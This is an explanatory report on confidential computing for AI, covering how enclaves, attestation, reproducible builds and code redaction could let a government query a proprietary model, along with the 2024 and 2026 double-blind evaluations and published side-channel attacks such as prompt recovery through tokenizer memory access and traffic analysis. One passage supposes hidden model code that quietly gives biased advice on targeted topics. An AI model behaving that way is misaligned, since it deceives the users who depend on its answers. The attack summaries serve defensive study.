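RAND's conditions were a target when it wrote them. It noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs lacked protection against physical attacks, and it considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. It also intended the enclave to be used with other safeguards. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and SL5 for eight. SL4 also includes a hardware limit on outgoing traffic, so that all connections together could carry only about 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year. At that rate, a thief who defeated the enclave would need about twenty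 years to copy all the weights out over the network.

### Why every party has to build the loader

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the loader's source code, because a single bad line could leak the weights or the drafts.

They also accept a version in which only the owner and the host see the code. The owner guards against leaks of weights, and the host guards against leaks of customers' data. A hospital might accept that, but the ministry distrusts the host, so it needs code that it can read itself or give to an auditor of its choice.

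The enclave runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Whoever builds the binary could add code that isn't in the source, so reading the source is not enough. If the owner alone builds the loader, the owner could add code that copies the ministry's queries, and if the host alone builds it, the host could add code that copies the weights. Attestation would not reveal either addition.

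A reproducible build solves this because anyone who compiles the same source gets the same binary. One party builds and publishes the loader. The others build it too, compare their results with the published file and discard their own copies. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a similar system for testing a secret AI model on secret questions. It points out that a single honest party can expose a substituted program by rebuilding from the source and publishing the mismatch. A small ministry could therefore leave the checking to an auditor or to another government that uses the service.

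Getting identical results is hard. Building an enclave program usually involves compiling the code, packaging it with the libraries it needs, and turning the package into an enclave image. Every step has to be reproducible, and even a different time stamp in the file will change the hash. Google publishes the source and the expected measurements of the operating system for Confidential Space, its enclave service. But according to Trask and colleagues, outsiders still can't reproduce the individual builds, because the process takes private signing keys as inputs.

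If a build is not reproducible, the parties can use tools to compare the binary with the source, or rely on a third party to build the loader and vouch for it. Both options are weaker than a reproducible build, because the first depends on an analyst noticing a well-hidden change and the second adds another organisation that the ministry and the owner must both trust.

Trask and colleagues accept that nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers of software, the CPU's microcode and the firmware of its security processor. They are somewhat reassured that these layers are the same for every user, so a host can't prepare a special version for one victim. They don't mention NVIDIA's CUDA software in this context, but it is also closed, so the ministry would have to trust NVIDIA even if it rebuilt the loader perfectly.

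Matching builds also fail to catch a problem in a tool that everyone shares. If the owner, the host and the ministry all download the same sabotaged compiler, they will all produce the same sabotaged loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference showing that build tools for an earlier Intel enclave came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced them. The white paper recommends starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the loader needs, which at least gives the auditors less to check.

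### Inference code that the owner will not show

An open loader suits an owner whose only secrets are the weights and the architecture. But inference code, which runs the model, can also contain trade secrets, such as the methods that make the model fast. In a small pilot in 2024, all parties saw and approved all the code. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that this left the model's architecture visible, which did no harm because the model was public. The owner of a frontier model would object to that exposure.

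*Double Blind Evals* proposes redacting parts of the inference code. This code is a long series of calls to functions in public libraries such as PyTorch. Each function does something simple, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and only the way the owner combines them is secret. The parties first agree on a list of functions that calculate but cannot send data anywhere. The owner may then black out any part of its code that calls only functions on the list.

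Suppose the owner submits 300 lines of code and hides 120 of them. The ministry sees the other 180, along with a statement from a checking program in the enclave that the hidden lines only add, multiply and sort. The ministry doesn't have to take the owner's word for this, because it can read the checking program's source and attestation covers that program. The check would fail if a hidden line contained code to open a network connection. A ministry could redact its own secret analysis code in the same way.

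If no single step can send data out, no combination of the steps can do so directly. This protection depends on a good list of functions and a strict checker. A function that writes to a file may look harmless, but an approved part of the program could then send the file elsewhere. Hidden code could also pass a message to the host by varying how long it takes to answer, which a list of functions would not prevent.

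The method also doesn't show that the answers are honest. Hidden code could recognise questions about fishing quotas and return slightly worse advice without sending any data out. The weights could contain the same bias, and the ministry can't inspect those either. Confidential computing keeps the ministry's drafts from the owner, but the ministry still has to test the model to judge its advice.

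No one has yet fully applied redaction to a proprietary model. When Trask and colleagues tested one of Google's Gemini models in 2026, they decided replacing all its proprietary functions with open ones was too big an engineering job. The testers agreed to go ahead even though they could neither inspect some of the code nor check it against a list.

Earlier research aimed to hide the whole program. *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* studies how to verify that a secret program working on someone's data obeys the owner's privacy rules, without exposing its code. That work used Intel's older SGX enclaves, which protect a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

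### How a sound enclave can still give up its secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several weaknesses that come from the way people build and run the system, which they call introduced risks. For example, a thief who can edit the policy that controls access to encryption keys does not need to break a chip.

The simplest attack uses debug mode, which the hardware provides so that developers can look inside an enclave while they write the loader. If the key service does not check the debug setting in the attestation report, the host can start the approved loader in debug mode, let it collect the key and read the weights.

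Retired loaders are a less obvious risk. Suppose the parties find a bug in version 6 of the loader that lets an attacker take control of it. They write and approve version 7, then move the service to it. If the key service still accepts version 6, anyone who kept a copy can start it on a genuine chip, obtain a valid report, receive the key and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The owner must remove version 6 from its policy as soon as version 7 is running, and the ministry must remove it from its own list because the host could use the old version to read queries.

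Removing the old version doesn't help if someone has already used it to steal the key. The owner then has to encrypt the weights again with a new key, but a thief who also copied the old encrypted file can still open it. A thief without the key might keep the file in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption later, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic count the theft of encrypted weights as a real loss.

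The need for updates also limits what an in-enclave key can achieve. Version 7 can't use a key that exists only in version 6 unless version 6 transfers it, and someone has to specify which successor may receive it. RAND recommends that the enclave run only audited and signed code, but then whoever can sign new code can approve a loader that leaks the weights, which is much the same power as editing a key policy. RAND's general rules for sensitive code would help. They require at least two people to approve each change and, at SL4, a delay of around 24 hours so that others can notice and block it. The ministry would be better off if one of the required signatures were its own.

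Attestation sometimes fails to identify which program is requesting a key. Confidential AI found this problem while adding key release to its own version of Kubernetes. Its attestation covered the virtual machine as it was at launch, but the individual programs started later, so two programs on the same machine had identical reports. If the key broker had relied on those reports alone, any program on an approved machine could have fetched a key meant for another program. The company had to add a separate proof of which program was making the request.

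Good records can limit the damage from such mistakes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise the owner to log every use of the key service so that an unexpected request for the key stands out. Under NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, a system must record attestations and key releases without recording prompts, answers, weights or keys.

### NVIDIA's design for customers' own machines

That condition is part of a larger reference architecture that NVIDIA published to show how a developer could deploy a proprietary model on a customer's premises, where the customer keeps its data and the developer keeps its weights secret. This setup closely matches the local hosting that a ministry might want.

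The order of events resembles the first half of the eight-message exchange. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds the virtual machine's software, encrypts the model and places the key in a key service on the customer's site. The operator starts the virtual machine, a verifier sends a nonce and checks the reports, and the key service releases the key. The model then starts accepting requests. Unlike Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the nine steps don't include a separate check by the user's own computer, although NVIDIA says elsewhere that both parties can verify the environment.

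NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibility among seven parties. The model provider defines the software but cannot access the customer's systems, stored data or logs. The customer decides what data goes in and what the system may log, but never sees readable weights or their keys. The machine operator must keep the machines running and also never sees readable weights or their keys. A separate key-release authority enforces the policy and by default has no control over the machines. The other three parties are the supplier of the confidential computing software, the developers of the customer's applications and the end users.

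NVIDIA's design differs most from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's in that the model provider alone builds the software. NVIDIA argues that the parties "don't need unrestricted review of each other's proprietary source code" and can instead agree on signed files, measurements, permitted network connections and rules for logging. For high-assurance deployments, it suggests source review, outside audits or evidence of reproducible builds. It also says the design does not protect against "a malicious guest image supplied by the model provider" (the guest image is the software that runs in the virtual machine).

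This gap is serious for a foreign ministry, but local hosting narrows it. The ministry controls the building's network and can block every outgoing connection, so a malicious program could still copy the fisheries drafts but could not send them abroad. Keeping the key service on site helps because the server then does not need to contact the owner. Attestation normally requires NVIDIA's list of correct GPU measurements, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* recommends downloading it in advance if the server has no internet connection. However, an isolated server will receive notice of revoked NVIDIA certificates late or never.

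Under foreign hosting, the host controls the network instead of the ministry, so a malicious program could send the drafts anywhere the host allowed. The ministry would need open source code and reproducible builds, regardless of what NVIDIA considers sufficient for a business customer.

The on-site key service protects the ministry but could expose the owner's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone but the owner controls the key service, and only software policies protect it, that party can decrypt the weights. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, so the owner will care who that administrator is. A ministry employee could release the weights to the ministry, while an employee of the owner would need regular access to a government server room. The architecture allows the key service to use a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant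 device for storing keys. The owner could insist on configuring and sealing the device before delivery, but it would still operate in the ministry's building.

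## Has it worked with a proprietary model and a government body?

Two experiments have run a government body's questions on a developer's model inside an enclave. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic rehearsed the procedure with a public model and public data. In 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a proprietary Google model with questions it had never released. Both experiments used PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets organisations compute jointly on data they don't show each other.

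Both were evaluations, in which a tester sends a model a list of questions and grades the answers. Testers keep their questions secret because a developer that has seen them may train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and that model's score would mean little. Trask and colleagues, reporting on the 2026 experiment, cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A tester is therefore in much the same position as the fisheries ministry, with secret queries for a model it doesn't hold.

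### The 2024 rehearsal

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, as a stand-in for one of its own models. The UK institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of confidential test questions.

Each organisation ran PySyft on its own small cluster, which held its "secret" item and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. The enclave ran separately on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a server with AMD's SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services checked the enclave. Before the clusters and the enclave could connect, the organisations had to change their firewall rules and approve each route.

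The test then went through these steps:

1. A researcher studied the mock versions and wrote the test code against them.
2. The researcher submitted the code with a set of policies on what it could take in, how it would run and who would get the output.
3. Staff at the institute and at Anthropic each reviewed the code and policies, with the option of verifying the enclave for themselves, and signed their approval.
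4. The two clusters sent the real model and the real questions to the enclave over encrypted connections, and the enclave ran the code.
5. The enclave returned the results to the researcher who had started the job, erased what was left and shut down.

With everyone on the same call, writing and approving the job took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People's work took up the rest, about 96 per cent of the time, even though the task was about as simple as such a task can be. The timing excludes getting the internal permissions each organisation needed to take part. Participants also told Trask and colleagues that the process showed them too much technical detail, and that they wanted something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

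The rehearsal showed that staff at two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave. Both items were public and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, so the rehearsal could not show whether either organisation would trust the enclave with something valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the 2024 test did not reach the main goal of protecting real secrets on both sides.

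### The 2026 evaluations of Gemini

For the second experiment, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a light model whose weights it has not published. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation, tested the model first. It used questions from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, taken from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The questions were meant to elicit help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm, among other things. Singapore's institute then tested the model with its own private prompts for eliciting content that would be harmful in Singapore.

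The enclave ran in Google's Confidential Space. AVERI's test used a server with Intel TDX and one 80 GB H100 GPU. PySyft ran inside the enclave alongside Google's own software for running Gemini.

The procedure resembled the one from 2024, but this time both sides had secrets worth protecting. One party starts the enclave and pays for it, so that party can switch it off but has no other privilege. Each side requests a signed measurement of the enclave's software, then uploads its secret and the code to use it. Each reviews the other's code, which may be partly redacted, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. The parties agree in advance who will get the results. In the first evaluation, AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them.

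| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Host | Microsoft | Google |
| Chips | AMD CPU, NVIDIA H100 | Intel CPU, NVIDIA H100 |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Who approved the code | UK institute and Anthropic | Google and the tester |
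| Who received the answers | The researcher who started the job | The tester |

A government body has used a proprietary model in an enclave, and both sides were willing to do this. The published evidence shows little beyond that. The technical report contains no scores, prompt counts or timings. Its figure of less than 5 per cent for the enclave's slowdown comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not from the experiment. The report describes AVERI's set-up in some detail but has only a few sentences on Singapore's evaluation, the one evaluation with a government body. Fifteen of the report's thirty authors list Google as an employer, and most of the others work for the organisations that took part.

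### Could Google have read the prompts?

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the result for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. They state that the evaluator could not see Gemini's weights and that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

The claim about the weights is easier to accept because Gemini stayed in Google's own cloud and the testers could reach it only through code that Google had approved. Google took about as little risk as a model owner can under foreign hosting.

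The claim about the prompts rests on an assumption that Trask and colleagues state openly. They don't describe the enclave as impossible to break. They argue that the cloud provider and the chipmaker would have to collude to break it. The chip encrypts the memory and signs the measurements, so to get round either obstacle the provider would need the chipmaker to leak a key or certify a false one. A tester who thinks the two companies have no good reason to conspire can therefore trust the result. (The argument leaves out a provider that attacks the chips in its own building.)

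For this to work, the tester has to know which measurement to expect and be able to trust whoever checks the chip's signature. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 evaluations fully met neither condition. Google's services verified the attestation report and signed the outcome, and Google also built the operating system inside the enclave. Outsiders have validated the build process but can't reproduce the individual builds. The testers also couldn't read part of Google's software for running Gemini or restrict it to approved functions.

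Google could have cheated by building a version of the operating system that copied the prompts to a file, adding the new hash to its published list of correct values and letting its own verification service approve the result. The testers would have seen a valid attestation, and Intel and NVIDIA would not have known. The hidden code was another possible route, because it needed the prompts in readable form to run the model. It received them through a channel between programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network connection, but the technical report doesn't say whether anything stopped it from opening one.

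Nothing suggests that Google did any of this, and getting caught would have harmed it far more than a few test prompts would have helped it. But the no-collusion argument is meant to protect a tester even if one company is dishonest, and a company that is the cloud provider, the model owner and the verifier may be able to cheat alone. The 2024 rehearsal separated the roles better, since Anthropic supplied the model and Microsoft ran the cloud, but it involved nothing worth stealing.

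The 2026 arrangement does protect against accidents and rogue employees. Prompts sent through an ordinary service can accidentally end up in a log and later in a training set. An enclave that keeps no logs prevents that, and a single engineer can't get into it. This probably covered most of what AVERI was worried about. A leak would also do less lasting harm to MLCommons, which can write new prompts, than to a ministry whose neighbour learns its final quota.

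One of the three weaknesses already has a remedy. In June, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Confidential Space customers could have Intel's verification service check the attestation instead of Google's. The security firm NCC Group had tested that combination the year before, according to its *Public Report*. Using Intel's service adds little new risk, because the customer already relies on Intel's chip. The service would not help with the other two weaknesses, the hidden code and the builds that outsiders can't reproduce.

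It would also help if the cloud provider owned neither the model nor the data. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service for testing medical models on patient records. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the service as hiding both the records and the model's code. If a hospital owns the records and another company owns the model, Google has no stake in either secret, which is closer to the situation the no-collusion argument assumes.

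Even if the companies were perfectly separate, the ministry would still have a problem, because Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American. Trask and colleagues ask whether a cloud provider and a chipmaker have an incentive to collude. That is a sensible question about two businesses, but the lack of an incentive is less reassuring if one government can give orders to both.

### Services that hide queries from their own operator

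Apple, Google and Meta each run a service that promises users that the company can't read what they send. These services reach far more people than any experiment, but they protect only the users' data. Users have no access to the weights, and the companies don't promise to hide the weights from anyone. The services therefore test only the part of the arrangement that the ministry cares about most, the privacy of what it sends.

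**Google's Private AI Compute** began in November 2025 with features for Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, promised that nobody but the user could access the data, "not even Google". The models run on Google's own AI chips (TPUs). According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the ordinary processors use AMD's enclaves, while the TPUs run on a hardened platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE".

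Google hired NCC Group to review the design. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it but did not examine the AMD-based platform or the phone apps. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that users get strong protection from malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data.

The reason is that the phone relies on Google to decide which servers to trust instead of checking the chip's report itself. It encrypts the data with a fixed public key, and a key store inside Google holds the private key. The key store decrypts only for servers that Google's central control system has approved. If Google made that system approve a modified server, the server could copy users' data elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that handle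 the readable data. They know of no commercially reasonable precaution that Google neglected. The phrase "not even Google" therefore fairly describes what a single Google administrator can see, but it overstates the protection against the company as a whole.

Outsiders could check little when the service launched. Google publishes a hash of each server program before it handles any traffic, so outsiders can tell whether a program has changed but not what it does. Google planned to let experts inspect the programs and the attestation evidence later.

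**Meta's Private Processing** runs AI features for WhatsApp, whose messages Meta can't normally read. It uses AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, so its hardware is similar to what the ministry would find at a cloud company. The service added a private chat mode in May 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) describes the service's secure environment as one "that even Meta can't see".

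Before the launch of the original service, Meta paid the security firm Trail of Bits to spend twelve weeks looking for flaws. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 of them, eight with high severity. Several would have defeated the protection while the attestation still looked valid:

- The enclave loaded a file of settings after the hardware had measured the software. An insider at Meta could have added a setting that loaded malicious code at startup, and the measurement would not have changed.
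- The attestation reports contained no nonce. An attacker who broke into one enclave a single time could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and presented the old report to every user who connected.
- The system believed the firmware's own statement of which security patches it had, instead of checking AMD's certificate. Old firmware with known holes could have passed as new.
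- The servers that ran the language model did not verify the GPUs' attestation at all.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It explained why it left the other eight, all minor, so every serious flaw was at least partly fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) attributes the flaws to the implementation rather than the idea of an enclave, and predicts similar mistakes in other services. Meta has a large security staff and still missed the nonce, a basic part of a textbook exchange. A smaller host might do worse, and the ministry would see a valid report whether or not the implementation had such flaws. The ministry should therefore ask for an audit like this one first.

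Outsiders can read the audits and look for flaws, and can earn up to $50,000 for a successful attack on a running enclave. In April 2026 they still could not fully reproduce the enclave's software, although Meta had made progress. Trail of Bits rated this inability as a high-severity flaw in itself.

**Apple's Private Cloud Compute** started in 2024 on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud, on servers that use Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Titan, Google's security chip. This makes it the closest of the three to the ministry's case, because Apple's software now runs on machines operated by another company.

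Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the protections Apple added to avoid relying on the enclave alone. Apple counts Google's software outside the enclave as part of the trusted computing base and opens it to inspection too. A permanent ledger lists every Google machine in the service, which makes it harder to add a doctored one unnoticed. Wherever a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation must use two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a thief with one vendor's signing key would still need the other's. Apple said in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

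Apple promises to publish every program that runs in the service and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. According to SecurityWeek, it also released source code for several key components of the original version, along with tools for running the software in a virtual machine. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, judged Apple's service the furthest along of the three on security and privacy, but noted that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds.

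| Service | Whose secret it protects, and from whom | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Private AI Compute | Phone users' data, from Google's staff | Hashes of the server programs; a summary of the audit |
| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp and Meta AI users' messages, from Meta | Audit reports; the running service, through a bug bounty |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Device users' requests, from Apple and Google | All programs, as promised; research access to live servers |

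Apple alone decides which software its devices will trust, and Google only supplies the machines. A government with that much control would have little to fear from hidden code, but it might lack Apple's other advantages. Apple had enough bargaining power to get help with the parts it doesn't own. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Google's engineers worked with Apple's on an open-source version of the software beneath the enclave. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla expect the work to benefit Google's other customers. A small state couldn't commission the same work, so it would have to hope they are right. Apple also chose the models that it runs. The owner of a closed frontier model would want a say in the software that handles its weights, so the government would again have to negotiate over the loader's code.

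### From one GPU to a ministry's daily work

Some of what the ministry needs already exists. H100 support in Confidential Space became generally available in June 2026. In the same announcement, Lugani and Narjala released open-source tools that encrypt a prompt on the user's computer so that only a verified enclave can read it, which means the ministry would no longer have to write that software itself.

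Larger models are a harder problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran entirely on one GPU, but the largest models need several servers, and no published test has shown confidential mode working well across several servers on NVIDIA hardware. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many servers as their next step. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models across many machines, which verify each other and encrypt what they send, on infrastructure built for millions of queries a second. This is good evidence that queries can be kept hidden at large scale. But Google designs the AI chips, writes the software, owns the model and does the verifying, so the system offers little assurance to a government that distrusts Google.

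Daily use would also change the work of approval. In both experiments, the parties approved one job, ran it once and closed the enclave. A ministry would approve each version of the software and then use it for thousands of queries. If the host released a version every week and each needed a 28-minute call, the calls would take about 24 hours a year, which is little for a foreign ministry. Reading the code would take much longer, because real serving software is much larger than a script that runs GPT-2 on five rows. By 2026, Trask and colleagues had concluded that legal agreements and code review held up such projects more than computing speed did. If an urgent security fix came during a negotiation, the ministry would have to approve the new code in a hurry or go without the service.

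The ministry's lawyers would also want the model to work with the same treaty files for months, whereas a test question can be answered without any history. Apple and Google avoid much of the risk of stored data by keeping nothing after they answer the request or the user's session ends. For the ministry, either its own computers would have to send the files again each time, or the service would have to store them encrypted under a key that only the ministry's enclaves could obtain. Neither experiment tried storing files this way.

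The developers of frontier models may build some of this for their own reasons. After a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats in a copyright case, the company said it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that it can't read them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* put the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70 per cent. If they do, the ministry could get a confidential frontier model without asking for special treatment. It would still need a verifier that the developer doesn't run, and software that somebody other than the developer can rebuild.

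## What can a host learn through software and network traffic alone?

A host can spy on an enclave without physically opening the server. It runs the hypervisor and carries all the enclave's traffic, so it can observe which parts of memory the enclave uses, how long each step takes and how much encrypted text goes back and forth, even though it can't read the ministry's drafts directly. When such a trace reveals a secret, engineers call it a side channel.

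### Reading prompts through the tokenizer

Before a model processes a query, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. Each entry has its own location in memory, so anyone who knows the table's layout and sees which locations the tokenizer reads can work out the text.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts from virtual machines protected by Intel TDX by tracking which memory the machines accessed, without decrypting anything. They acted as a malicious host that controls the hypervisor but never touches the hardware. TDX lets a host temporarily block parts of a virtual machine's memory for legitimate tasks, such as moving the machine, and the host can then see which part the machine tries to access next. The researchers combined this with timing tests on the CPU's cache, a small, fast memory for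 recently used data, to narrow each access down to 64 bytes.

The researchers tried to recover 500 one-sentence questions, observing each only once, and used another language model to clean up the results. With a small Llama model, the recovered text was on average 91.5 per cent similar to the original, and 287 questions matched exactly. With a small Gemma model, the average similarity was 94.2 per cent, and 316 matched exactly. In a second test, which used invented personal profiles as prompts, they recovered complete credit card details from 79.2 per cent of the profiles with Llama and 93.6 per cent with Gemma. A user would hardly notice the attack, because tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

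The test conditions favoured the attacker. The virtual machine had a single processor core and ran everything on the CPU, using one popular program for running small models. The accuracy figures also apply only once the host has found the table in memory. Finding it took about six hours and thousands of the host's own prompts, although the host only has to repeat the search when the program restarts. The paper reports no test of the attack on a production server, which handles many users' requests at once.

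Moving the model to a confidential GPU would not help, because the tokenizer usually stays on the CPU. Nor would encrypting the weights, because the attacker needs only the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it recognises. Hornetz and colleagues say the attack would not directly apply to a completely private vocabulary, but they consider such vocabularies rare. A developer that hosts its own model knows the vocabulary anyway. The ministry could make the host's preparation harder by using an enclave that accepts queries only from the ministry's computers.

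In November 2025, the researchers warned Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for AI, including Google, Apple and Anthropic. The attack worked on all three generations of Intel server chips they tried. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), an announcement from April, says that software inside the enclave can prevent this kind of attack by following Intel's guidelines. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) classes the techniques as known behaviour outside AMD's threat model. Both companies therefore leave the problem to whoever writes the software in the enclave. Hornetz and colleagues agree that software can protect the tokenizer, but say that closing the cache channels would require hardware changes.

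### A tokenizer that hides its lookups

The software fix is to make every lookup appear the same from outside. Oblivious RAM, a cryptographic technique, does this by shuffling the table and adding dummy lookups, so the memory locations accessed don't reveal which entries the program needed.

The protection used to be slow. Hornetz and colleagues found that it made lookups take 52 to 369 times as long, but considered this acceptable because each lookup still took only microseconds, far less than running the model. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagreed in *OTRO* after testing a complete system with Intel TDX and an H100 GPU. With a standard form of oblivious RAM, users waited on average 3.1 times as long for the first word of an answer. This measurement is more relevant to the ministry because a GPU runs the model so quickly that a slow tokenizer delays it.

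Lee and colleagues then built a faster version of their method, which is slowed by having to reshuffle the table after a certain number of lookups. The table's contents never change while the model is running, so they keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle the used ones in the background. They also feed a long prompt to the GPU in pieces, so the GPU can process one piece while the CPU tokenizes the next.

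For three of the four models tested, prompts of 100,000 words took 2 to 4 per cent less time than with an ordinary tokenizer, though the comparison is unfair to the ordinary tokenizer, which did not process prompts in pieces. With 2,000-word prompts, the wait for the first word roughly doubled, but only to about a quarter of a second. The copies took up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory. The fourth and smallest model read prompts too fast for the reshuffling to keep up, and its delay stayed at 1.4 to 1.9 times the normal one for long prompts. A frontier model might avoid that problem because it does more work per word, but nobody has published a test.

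The ministry can insist on such a tokenizer, since it would be part of the loader that the ministry has to approve.

The host would still learn the length of each prompt. Lee and colleagues tested how far an observer with a list of 20,000 real prompts could narrow down which one a user had sent. Length alone typically left about 46 candidates, and about two for prompts longer than 500 bytes. A real host has no list of everything the ministry might write, but it may well have the drafts that both delegations have exchanged. If six versions of the fisheries treaty are in circulation, the exact length of an attachment could reveal which one the lawyers are working on. Padding every upload to one of a few standard sizes would prevent this, as long as the processing time doesn't reveal the true length.

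### Weights from patterns in encrypted memory

A different side channel, in AMD's memory encryption, threatens the model owner. AMD acknowledges that the same value at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so a host that can read the ciphertext can tell whether a value has changed, but not what it is.

In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used these repetitions to copy neural networks running on AMD's enclaves. They trained a separate network to turn the pattern of repetitions into weights for a substitute model, which does the same job as the original with different weights. For a task with two possible answers, the host needed to observe only one run of the original, without sending it a query. In the main tests on such tasks, the substitutes were right in 77 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 90 to 98 per cent for the originals and about half for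 guessing.

This is still far from stealing a frontier model. The attacked models were mostly image classifiers, and for the largest type the researchers recovered only certain layers and assumed the rest were public. For the smaller models they simulated the data collection, because the real tool did not work with current AMD firmware. The networks also ran on the CPU, but a frontier model does most of its calculations in the GPU's own memory, where the host can't see even the ciphertext. Customers who train a copy on the model's answers are probably a bigger threat to its owner.

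AMD has since made the ciphertext harder to read. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to another side-channel paper, points to a feature called Ciphertext Hiding on its Zen 5 processors. According to the Linux 6.18 kernel notes, a host that tries to read the memory when the feature is on gets a fixed value. The host has to turn the feature on, so an owner should ask for proof that it has done so before releasing its weights. Intel TDX already returns a fixed value. Neither measure stops someone from recording the ciphertext with a device on the memory wires.

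### Flaws in the isolation itself

Some attacks exploit a mistake in the enclave, which the vendor can usually correct. *CacheWarp* (Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues) demonstrated one such attack on SEV-SNP, which AMD had said would prevent all attacks on a virtual machine's integrity. A malicious hypervisor could undo selected changes that a virtual machine had just made to its own memory. For instance, if a program had just recorded that a visitor was not allowed in, the record might revert to an older value that allowed the visitor in.

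AMD learned of the flaw in April 2023, according to SecurityWeek, and rated it medium severity. It affected three generations of AMD's server chips, but Tom's Hardware reported in *AMD CacheWarp Vulnerability Afflicts Previous Gen EPYC Server CPUs, Patch Issued* that only the third got a fix. The missing fixes matter little here, because AMD introduced SEV-SNP with the third generation and a confidential service would not use the older chips. AMD also published the version numbers that appear in a repaired chip's attestation report, so the ministry's verifier can reject a server without the fix.

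*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a similar problem in Intel's TDX module, which protects every enclave on the server. A flaw might have let a malicious virtual machine read the module's memory one bit at a time, and a host could start such a machine itself. Intel has issued an advisory.

Other repairs have been bypassed. Intel designed TDX to stop a host from pausing an enclave after every instruction to follow a program step by step. Researchers got around the first defence by slowing down the processor, and Intel replaced it. Rauscher, Wilke, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) then got around the replacement and used a single run to recover the secrets that generate one-time passwords. Hornetz and colleagues note that each pause takes about 3.7 milliseconds, so a program could detect the delay, and that Intel has announced a fix.

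The ministry can manage a corrected flaw more easily than a side channel like TDXRay's. It can require a software version that includes the fix, but a fully updated Intel server with a leaky tokenizer would still produce a valid attestation report.

### What the size and timing of replies reveal

Even a perfect enclave has to send its answers over a network. Most chat services send each token as soon as the model generates it, so that the user can start reading. Encryption hides the text but not its length, so anyone watching the traffic, including the host, sees packets whose sizes and timing vary with the words of the answer.

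In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation's topic. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering, in 100 different wordings, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone.

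McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, an observer could find at least a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. For eight, the observer could find half. These are projections from a much smaller test, and McDonald and Bar Or advise caution. The test used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, so it could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an observer who caught a fifth of the target conversations would get five false alarms for each one caught.

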